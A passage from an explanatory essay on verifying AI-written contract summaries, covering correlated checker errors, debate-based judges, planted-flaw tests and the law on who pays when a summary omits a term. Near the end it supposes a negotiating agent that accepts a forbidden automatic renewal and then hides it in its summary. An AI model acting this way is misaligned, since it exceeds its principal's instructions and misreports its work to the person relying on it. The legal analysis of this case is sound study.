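Another method is to give a second model the contract without the summary, so that the summary cannot influence which terms the model picks. The second model lists the main terms, and software compares its list with the summary. The reader then checks every disagreement against the contract. A conflict between the list and the summary can reveal a distortion, and a term that appears in only one of them can reveal an omission. If both models leave out the same term, the reader gets no warning.

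The benefit therefore depends on how often the models fail together. Let p be the chance that each model omits a particular term, and let φ be the correlation between their omissions, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide:

P(both omit the term) = p² + φ × p(1 − p)

If each summary has a 40% chance of omitting the term, the chance that both omit it is 16% when the correlation between omissions is 0, about 25% when it is 0.39, and 40% when it is 1.

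A checker built on the same model as the summarizer is likely to repeat its errors. If the model left out data reuse because it gave the term little weight, it will probably give it little weight again when checking the summary. It may also misread the same definition both times. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so using another company's model as the checker removes only part of the problem.

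The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who had nine models from seven families decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to checking a summary's statement against a clause. The number of independent judges that a panel of k models is worth is roughly:

Effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

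For the nine models, this gives about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a lower average correlation of 0.21, which makes ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, even those from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement between two leading models on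 a contract term is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two careful people working separately, if the people's mistakes are less alike.

Two studies also directly tested how well models check their own work. In *PROVE* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, every model was worst at detecting errors in its own answers. Checks by another model scored 0.821 and self-checks scored 0.726, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Part of this gap may be because the other checker was always GPT-5.4, the strongest one tested. In mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own answers, but Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to find, even for Claude itself. A strong model could therefore still check its own summary better than a weak model could.

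None of these studies measured how often different models omit the same terms when summarizing contracts. Until someone does, a different, capable model is the sensible choice for a second reading, but its agreement should not count as proof that the summary is faithful.

### A model that argues for the other side

A checker can tell a second model to argue against the summary instead of asking it for a neutral opinion. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) assigned two copies of a model to argue that a summary was faithful and two to argue that it wasn't, regardless of which was true. The four debated for up to three rounds, and if they still disagreed, additional copies decided.

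The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected. On summaries of meetings, a single Llama 3 70B judge scored 68.2%, and a debate between copies of the model scored 75.1%. A debate without assigned positions scored 69.1%, so most of the gain came from forcing some copies to look for faults. The debate with assigned positions missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms.

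Koupaee and colleagues did not count omissions as unfaithful, so their method caught only invented and distorted statements. For a contract, the instruction could be more specific: "You are the supplier's lawyer. List every term you could enforce against a customer who has read only this summary." The model would then look in the contract for the notice deadline and the right to reuse data. This seems a promising way to find omitted burdens, but nobody appears to have tested it, and it would probably miss an omitted protection such as term 8. A second request, written for the customer's lawyer, could ask for rights the summary leaves out. The reader would still have to check each alleged problem against the contract, because a model told to find problems will report some that don't exist.

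### Contracts with planted flaws

One way to test a checker is to plant errors and count how many it finds. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) did this with real contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. They used five kinds of change, each in one form that made the contract conflict with itself and another that made it conflict with US law. For example, a clause saying that a supplier "shall deliver" goods might be changed to say that it will "make every effort" to deliver them.

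The table shows the share of planted changes that Gemini 2.5 Flash located in commercial contracts, calculated from the published miss rates.

| Kind of change | Found: conflict within the contract | Found: conflict with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | 51% | 50% |
| Inconsistent terms | 45% | 31% |
| Misused terminology | 45% | 58% |
| Omitted text | 41% | 34% |
| Misplaced or duplicated clauses | 57% | 54% |

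Omissions were among the hardest changes to find, though the differences between kinds of change were modest. GPT-4o mini located only 10% to 32% of the planted changes, depending on the kind. The scoring was generous, because a flagged passage counted as a match if it shared one sentence with the altered text. Even so, 76% to 86% of the passages Gemini flagged matched no planted change. Some of these passages may contain real flaws from the original contracts.

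The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers' discussion conflicts with their table. The discussion says that adding an example to the prompt reduced misses and increased false alarms, but the table mostly shows the reverse. If the table's columns were switched by mistake, Gemini found only 14% to 24% of the changes.

In an easier test, the models received the original and altered contracts together and had to detect whether there was any discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged at least 90% of the altered commercial contracts, but only about half of its flags were correct, and its overall accuracy was 47% to 50%, no better than chance.

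The four models were small or are now old, and current ones would probably do much better. The flaws were in the contracts themselves, so a summary could have repeated them and still been faithful. The study is still relevant to summaries because a checker has to detect when "shall" has become "make every effort", and these models often did not.

### How far automatic graders agree with people

Vendors need automatic graders because people cannot review millions of summaries. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) compared several graders with human ratings of short AI-written descriptions of hotels. The best grader was a small model trained to tell whether one text follows from another, rather than a chatbot acting as a judge. Its scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of people who saw an error, compared with 0.08 for an older model of the same type.

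Simply counting the words a description shared with its source reached 0.63. That would be a poor check for contracts, because "The cap applies to breaches of confidentiality" shares nearly all its words with term 8 but means the opposite.

When the researchers asked chat models to mark individual errors, GPT-4o marked 556, while two groups of people marked 320 and 315 in the same texts. OpenAI's o3-mini marked far too few, but the ones it marked were accurate. If a signing tool used a judge like GPT-4o, people would soon learn to ignore its warnings, while a judge like o3-mini would reassure them about faulty summaries. Asking the models to be more lenient, and giving them an example of a correct description, made them mark more errors.

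The human ratings were also unreliable. Only 24% of the paid annotators passed the attention checks, and experts who reviewed a sample of the marked errors found that slightly more than half were not errors. Low correlation with these ratings is therefore partly due to mistakes by the raters.

Graders may be better at judging a summary's overall coverage than at noticing one missing fact. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-ReSum* that a model's coverage scores matched people's perfectly on patent summaries. But the summaries came from six systems of very uneven quality, one of which turned "RIBS" into "bribs", so the match may reflect the large differences between systems. Models' accuracy scores barely correlated with people's on some long documents.

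A company can test its grader with little effort by deleting the notice deadline from one copy of a good contract summary, changing 90 days to 30 in another, and checking whether the scores fall. It should also include unaltered summaries, because otherwise a grader that gives every summary a low score would pass the test.

### When checking costs less than reading

A signer who wants to rule out every omission without help has to go through every clause, so they might as well read the contract instead of checking a summary against it. The same is true for a one-page agreement.

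Checking a summary takes less time than reading the contract if the signer checks only what the summary says and a few terms that matter to them. A 12,000-word contract takes 50 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reading seven linked passages of 100 words each takes about three minutes, and reading ten checklist answers with 100-word quotations takes about four more. Even if comparing and thinking double the time, the check takes about 15 minutes. For the customer with a two-year project, the most valuable part of the check is one question about renewal, which could save $48,000.

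The objection also depends on reading the contract being a reliable alternative. The homeowners who saw their policy's wording were no more accurate on average than those who didn't, so asking a few well-chosen questions may achieve more than reading for 50 minutes.

Cost matters even less when many people sign the same form. If a lawyer charges $1,200 to check one summary and 10,000 tenants rely on it, the check costs 12 cents per tenant. This works only if every tenant sees the text the lawyer approved. A tool that generates a new summary for each signer loses this advantage, because each version could contain a different mistake. The tool could still reuse an approved list of the form's important terms and check every new summary against it.

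The objection is strongest for a long, unusual contract that only one person will sign. No ready-made checklist will fit it well, and nobody else shares the work. If an overlooked clause could ruin the signer, they need to read the whole contract or pay someone to read it.

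## When the summary and the contract differ

A customer whose summary left out the 90-day notice deadline can easily let the sample agreement renew by accident. For the customer with the two-year project, the extra year costs $48,000, and they will probably protest that they never agreed to it. Whether they have to pay depends largely on who supplied the summary, even when its wording and the customer's mistake are the same.

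### Does approving the summary approve the deal?

The argument for the customer applies equally to any principal who approves an AI agent's deal. It has three premises:

1. The principal read only the summary.
2. The summary differed from the contract in a material way.
3. The principal would have refused the deal had they known.

The conclusion is that the approval does not express the principal's decision about the term they knew nothing about.

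The best objection to relying on the first premise is that people can agree to things they haven't read. Someone who buys a train ticket accepts conditions of travel they have never seen. Likewise, a principal who clicks "approve" means to accept the contract, and the summary was only their reason for doing so. This describes the approval fairly, but people who accept unseen conditions usually expect familiar kinds of terms, so the objection is weaker for a term that would surprise them.

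The second premise proves little if the principal already expected the missing term. Many business subscriptions renew automatically, and an experienced buyer may assume there is a deadline for stopping the renewal. The argument therefore works only for material terms that the principal neither read nor expected.

The third premise is doubtful for the notice deadline. A customer who knew about it would probably have signed anyway and put the date in their calendar. The omission changed what they did 21 months later, when they should have given notice. The premise fits data reuse better, because a customer who objects to that term can avoid it only by refusing the deal or negotiating. A weaker premise, that the principal would have acted differently in some way, supports a claim for compensation from whoever caused the mistake, but not the conclusion that the principal never agreed to the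 deal.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion may not follow, because people can knowingly accept the risk of an error. Company directors have long approved deals after reading a lawyer's memo, aware that the memo might be wrong. Someone who takes that kind of risk to save time has still made a decision, and it covers the outcome they hoped to avoid.

How much risk a signer accepts by relying on a summary depends on how likely they thought a costly omission was. Suppose the summary might leave out a deadline, and missing it would cost the customer $48,000. A lawyer would charge $1,200 to read the contract and would certainly catch the deadline. Skipping the lawyer saves money on average if the chance of the loss is below 1,200/48,000, or 2.5%. A customer who puts the chance at 1% expects to lose $480, so relying on the summary is sensible. If the real chance is 10%, the expected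 loss is $4,800, ten times the risk the customer accepted. These numbers are invented, but signers have no measured omission rates for current models to use instead.

If a lawyer carelessly misses the deadline, the client is still bound by the contract, but the lawyer may have to compensate them. A customer who relies on a chatbot may have no one to claim from.

A principal can therefore approve a contract without deciding on every material term in it. That doesn't mean the supplier should lose the third year's fees, since the supplier may have done nothing wrong and had no way of knowing what the customer read.

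### What a principal must know to ratify a contract

The argument comes closest to succeeding under the law of ratification. The main US statement of that law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary that courts often follow although it is not legislation. Under section 4.06, a principal who ratifies an act without knowing the material facts is not bound if they were unaware that they lacked that knowledge.

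In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, quotes the Restatement's official comments on this point. A principal is not bound by an uninformed ratification "unless the principal chose to ratify with awareness that such knowledge was lacking". A principal also takes the risk if they had "knowledge of facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate further" and approved the act without investigating. In one of the Restatement's examples, a principal approves an agent's purchase of a chandelier without inspecting the chandelier, knowing that it came out of an old building. If the chandelier needs expensive rewiring, the principal bears the cost.

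The case concerned a marketing company, Click Media, whose agent had sent unlawful advertising by text message. Click Media knew that the agent might use text messages, and their contract required the agent to obey the law. The court held that neither fact was a warning sign, because text marketing was common. Click Media had therefore not ratified the unlawful messages.

Other sources state the knowledge requirement differently. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction, requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". The California Civil Code's *Section 2314 ratification rescinded* allows a principal to rescind a ratification made with "imperfect knowledge of the material facts". But in a 2019 case described in Proskauer's *A Radical Change to Ratification*, the Ninth Circuit held that a loan holder could have ratified its debt collectors' actions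 through willful ignorance. A dissenting judge thought the ruling came close to making the loan holder liable regardless of fault.

A New Mexico decision in the Caselaw Access Project, an archive of court opinions, follows an earlier Restatement in treating facts as material for this purpose if they substantially affect whether an obligation exists or how far it extends, but not if they affect only the value of the deal. The notice deadline should qualify, because it determines whether the customer owes another year's fees. The fact that a competitor charges half as much probably would not, although it could easily change the customer's decision.

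Whether a reader of an AI summary is aware of their own ignorance is harder to determine. A more sensible reading of section 4.06 is that the principal must realize that something material may be missing, not just that they haven't seen the whole contract. Everyone who reads a summary knows the latter, so if that were enough, the section would protect nobody who relied on one. A summary headed "Key terms" suggests that nothing material is missing. This reading is an inference, since no court appears to have applied the rule to an AI summary.

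The details of the summary would then matter. The summary scored earlier says the agreement renews automatically but omits the deadline for stopping the renewal. A reasonable reader would ask how to stop it, so a customer who doesn't ask is in much the same position as the buyer of the chandelier. A summary that says only that the agreement "runs for 24 months at $4,000 a month" doesn't mention renewal, so its reader has a better claim to have been unaware of it.

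Accuracy warnings also weaken the reader's position here. A customer who read "This summary does not cover renewal" and approved anyway would almost certainly bear the risk. The effect of a general warning that summaries may be incomplete is less clear. The customer could argue that it resembles the routine contract clause in Click Media's case, which did not oblige the company to investigate. The supplier could answer that the warning describes exactly the problem that occurred.

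### When ratification doesn't come into it

A principal needs to ratify an act only if the agent had no authority to do it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines two kinds of authority that bind a principal from the start. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done. It has apparent authority if the principal's own words or conduct lead the other party to reasonably believe that the agent is authorized. In either case, a misleading summary afterwards does not affect whether the contract binds the principal.

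Authority to make a deal doesn't necessarily extend to every clause in it. In a 2009 case reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a man signed his mother's nursing home admission papers without reading them. The papers included an optional arbitration agreement. The Supreme Court of Nebraska held that he had authority to sign the papers required for admission but not the arbitration agreement, so it did not bind her estate. By analogy, an agent sent to buy software could probably accept an ordinary renewal clause, but perhaps not an optional extra.

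If the agent only proposes terms and the customer signs the contract, the customer has made the contract directly and has nothing to ratify. Section 4.06 therefore does not help the customer, and the rules for people who sign contracts apply instead. The start-up Lio's purchasing agent, described earlier, works roughly this way, because a person confirms each proposal before it goes out.

### The duty to read

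Those rules are much harsher on someone who relied on a summary. In the English case *L'Estrange v F Graucob Limited* (1934), a company's order form excluded almost every promise the law would otherwise have implied. The court enforced the form against the buyer who had signed it. One judge said that without fraud or misrepresentation, "it is wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not". Lawyers often call this the duty to read, although signers are not required to read the document and simply bear the consequences of not doing so.

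One reason to treat a signature differently from a ratification is that the signer made the commitment personally, while someone who ratifies takes on a commitment that another person made without permission. Another is that the other party can see the signature but not what the signer read. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, argues that even ratification law has to balance the principal's consent against fairness to the other party. She notes in *Ratification* that a principal who appears to ratify a deal may be unable to deny it later if the other party reasonably relied on that appearance and would be harmed by the denial.

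The source of the summary matters because of the exception for misrepresentation. According to the New Law Journal, a claim for misrepresentation in England and Wales requires a false statement by the other party or its agent. If the supplier gave the customer the misleading summary, it may no longer be able to rely on the customer's signature. If the customer got the summary from their own chatbot, the supplier has made no false statement and can usually enforce the contract as written. The customer's consent is equally flawed in both cases, so the rule mainly determines who is responsible for the mistake.

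### When the other party describes its own terms

The closest old precedent to a faulty contract summary is *Curtis v. Chemical Cleaning and Dyeing Co* (1951), available on Trans-Lex. A customer took a wedding dress to a cleaner's shop, where an assistant asked her to sign a "receipt". When she asked why, the assistant told her that the shop would not accept liability for certain risks, including damage to the beads and sequins. The form actually excluded liability for "any damage howsoever arising", and the dress came back stained.

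The English Court of Appeal upheld an award of £32 10s to the customer. The shop could not rely on the clause, even though the assistant had misdescribed the form innocently and the full wording was on the paper the customer signed. Lord Justice Denning added that the clause could still protect the shop for damage to beads and sequins, so the assistant's summary in effect replaced the clause.

Denning also went further than the case required. He said that a half-truth can be a misrepresentation, and that in some circumstances failing to point out an exemption can give the impression that there isn't one. That would help a customer whose summary contained no false sentence. But the other two judges relied on what the assistant had said, and the case concerned a clause that excluded liability. It would be reasonable to extend the case to an omitted notice deadline, but a court could refuse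 to do so.

In *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011), the US Supreme Court was less willing to let a summary replace the full text. CIGNA had changed its pension plan from an annuity based on salary and length of service to a lump sum built up from annual contributions, as SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* explains. Employees sued over misleading descriptions of the change, including those in the plan summary that US law requires. The court held that these summaries tell people about a plan but "do not themselves constitute the terms of the plan" (quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *CIGNA Wins Big in Supreme Court*, 2011).

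Justice Stephen Breyer was concerned that binding summaries could lead administrators to give up simple language and write like lawyers (BenefitsPRO, 2011). This was one of the court's reasons, and it applies directly to AI summaries. If every sentence in a plain-English summary could override the contract, suppliers would be safest just copying the contract.

Yet if summaries never had legal consequences, suppliers would have little reason to get them right. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Retirement Plans* (2011), the court suggested a middle course in which judges might correct the plan's terms, hold the company to what it had told people, or order it to pay for the harm. Employees would have to show actual harm, but would not always have to prove that they had relied on the summary. The law firm describes this part of the opinion as dicta, remarks that were not necessary to the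 decision and do not bind later courts. The remedies also belong to US benefits law, so a software customer could use them only as an analogy.

Article 11(2) of the EU's Prospectus Regulation limits liability for the summary of a prospectus, the long document that describes an offering of shares or bonds. Nobody is liable on the basis of the summary alone unless, when read with the rest of the prospectus, it is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent, or lacks key information that would help investors decide whether to invest (EUR-Lex, 2026).

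This rule is a good model for contract summaries because it covers omissions as well as distortions. It doesn't make a company liable just because its summary is shorter than the prospectus. Under a similar rule for contract summaries, a supplier would be liable for leaving out the notice deadline, but not for leaving out the clause about signing separate copies. The regulation also bans cross-references in the summary, so a company cannot omit a key point and refer investors to a later page. EU institutions have been reviewing these liability rules. According to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, the European Commission was due to report on them by the end of 2025. But the June 2026 version of the regulation still contains the two conditions.

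*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the first well-known case about a chatbot's description of its owner's terms. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said he could apply within 90 days of the date his ticket was issued, even if he had already traveled, but it linked to a page saying that the airline did not accept applications after travel.

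Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance and a loss. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, so the airline owed him the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

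For contract summaries, the most useful finding is that a link to the correct information did not protect the airline. But Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether those terms would have defeated the claim. In a mailing-list discussion recorded in Daly's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), Steve Hedley called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Another participant wondered whether the missing terms included an entire agreement clause, under which the written contract replaces everything the parties said before. A supplier with such a clause would have a defense that the tribunal did not consider.

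In 2026 a higher court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, reached a similar result when it held a medical practice liable for misleading statements by its website's chatbot, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The court rejected the defense that the chatbot was a third party. Neither case involved a summary of a contract that the customer then signed, and no published decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to involve one.

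### Who pays for the missing deadline

The table shows how these rules apply to the customer who missed the deadline, assuming the contract is otherwise valid and no special statute on renewals applies. Consumers would often have more protection than this business customer.

| Who supplied the summary | Must the customer pay the supplier for the third year? | Who else might bear the loss? | How settled is this? |
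|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Perhaps not, if the summary gave a false impression | Nobody else | Old rules on misrepresentation, untested on AI contract summaries |
| Signing platform | Probably, unless the supplier is responsible for the tool | Possibly the platform | Open |
| Customer's own assistant | Yes | Possibly the AI provider | The duty to pay is settled, the provider's liability is open |
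| Customer's negotiating agent | Yes, if the agent had authority or the customer signed | Possibly the agent's provider | Settled for human agents, an inference for software |

The customer is in the strongest position if the supplier's own tool wrote the summary. A summary that says only that the agreement runs for 24 months suggests that it then ends. A court might follow the wedding dress case and stop the supplier from enforcing the renewal, or follow the Air Canada decision and award damages that put the customer where they would have been with an accurate summary. The customer would then have given notice in time, so the damages could reach $48,000, less the value of any use they made of the software in the third year.

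The claim is weaker if the summary mentioned the automatic renewal and left out only the deadline, because everything in the summary was true and the customer had a reason to ask how to stop the renewal. The supplier would also cite any accuracy warning and an entire agreement clause. A court may expect a company signing a $96,000 contract to take more care than a grieving airline passenger.

### The signing platform's summary

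A summary generated by the platform is a harder case because the supplier didn't write it and, in some services, couldn't see it before the customer did. The supplier can say that it made no false statement. The customer can reply that the supplier chose the platform and turned the feature on, and that the court in Hamm did not accept a third-party defense, although the chatbot in that case was on the practice's own website. Docusign's legal terms also make its paying customer, usually the sender, responsible for reviewing the AI's output. A signer could argue that a supplier who accepted this responsibility should not benefit from ignoring it.

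The signer could also sue the platform for negligence. They would have to show that the platform owed them a duty of care even though the supplier was paying for the service. The tribunal in Moffatt's case based the airline's duty on its commercial relationship with a customer, and a signer's relationship with a platform is more distant. The platform's disclaimers would make it harder to prove reasonable reliance if the signer saw them. It is less clear that the disclaimers affect the signer if they appear only in terms that the sender accepted.

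### The customer's own assistant

A customer who pasted the contract into their own chatbot almost certainly has to pay the supplier, because the supplier said nothing misleading and the customer's signature covers the whole contract. The customer's only possible claim is against the company that provides the chatbot.

The clearest decision on such claims so far went against the user. A man in China surnamed Liang asked an AI platform about universities and got the wrong location for a main campus. The chatbot then offered to bet 100,000 yuan that it was right. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court did not treat the promise as intended to have legal effect. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* explains that Chinese courts regard generative AI as a service and hold providers liable for faulty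 conduct, so an error alone does not make them liable. Under that approach, the customer would need to show more than an omitted deadline, such as that the provider knew about a serious defect and ignored it.

US courts have yet to settle the question. The Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports that a Californian sued OpenAI after relying on ChatGPT and ending up with allegedly defective confidentiality agreements. The plaintiff claims that OpenAI misrepresented how reliable ChatGPT is for legal advice. If the claim succeeds, a provider's advertising could matter as much as its disclaimers. In another case, a ChatGPT user sought help getting out of a settlement agreement, and the other party to the agreement sued OpenAI. Barnes & Thornburg's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Chatbot Engages in Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) calls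 liability for AI tools an open question.

What the customer can prove could depend on their chat history. It would show what the summary left out, but also whether the customer had asked about renewal and ignored the answer. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* describes a dispute over the purchase of a company in which a court used a chief executive's ChatGPT logs as evidence of the executive's intentions.

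### The customer's negotiating agent

If the customer's AI agent negotiated the contract and then summarized it, the customer will usually still owe the $48,000. If the customer signed after reading the summary, the duty to read applies. If the customer let the agent buy software within a budget, the agent probably had authority to accept an ordinary renewal clause. Both rules were made for people. The Restatement defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for another, so a court may instead treat the software as a tool through which the customer acted. That would make it even harder for the customer to deny the contract.

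Section 4.06 would help the customer in a narrower case. Suppose the customer told the agent never to accept an automatic renewal, the supplier knew this, and the agent accepted one anyway. The agent then sent a summary that didn't mention the renewal, and the customer approved the deal. The customer didn't know a material fact and had no reason to suspect it, so the approval would not bind them if the rules for human agents apply.

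Even then, the customer could not keep the price and reject the renewal. According to DeMott, most legal systems do not let a principal ratify only part of a contract against the other party's interests, since the other party never agreed to the reduced version. The customer would have to give up the whole deal. They might have used the software for two years before discovering the problem, and they would probably still owe something for that use.

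The customer would also have to act quickly. A principal who keeps the benefits of an unauthorized deal may appear to consent to it, so a customer who keeps using the software after learning about the renewal risks ratifying the contract with full knowledge. By then, the supplier may also have spent money setting up the software in reliance on the first approval, which would give it another argument against undoing that approval. Page writes in *Necessity Of Full Knowledge Of Facts*, a section of a treatise on contracts, that a principal can undo an uninformed ratification at least against those who have not acted on it in good faith.

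A human agent who hid the renewal could be liable to the customer. Under the Restatement, a principal's consent excuses an agent's disloyalty only if the agent disclosed the material facts, so a customer's approval of a misleading summary would not excuse the agent. But a principal who ratifies the agent's act after learning the truth can lose the claim. The California Supreme Court held, in a case about forged signatures, that ratification generally relieves the agent of liability to the principal. DeMott notes an exception for principals who ratify only to avoid a loss. If the agent is an AI, the customer would have to bring the claim against the company that made or supplied it. That company's terms may exclude liability, and no established rule imposes a human agent's duties on it.
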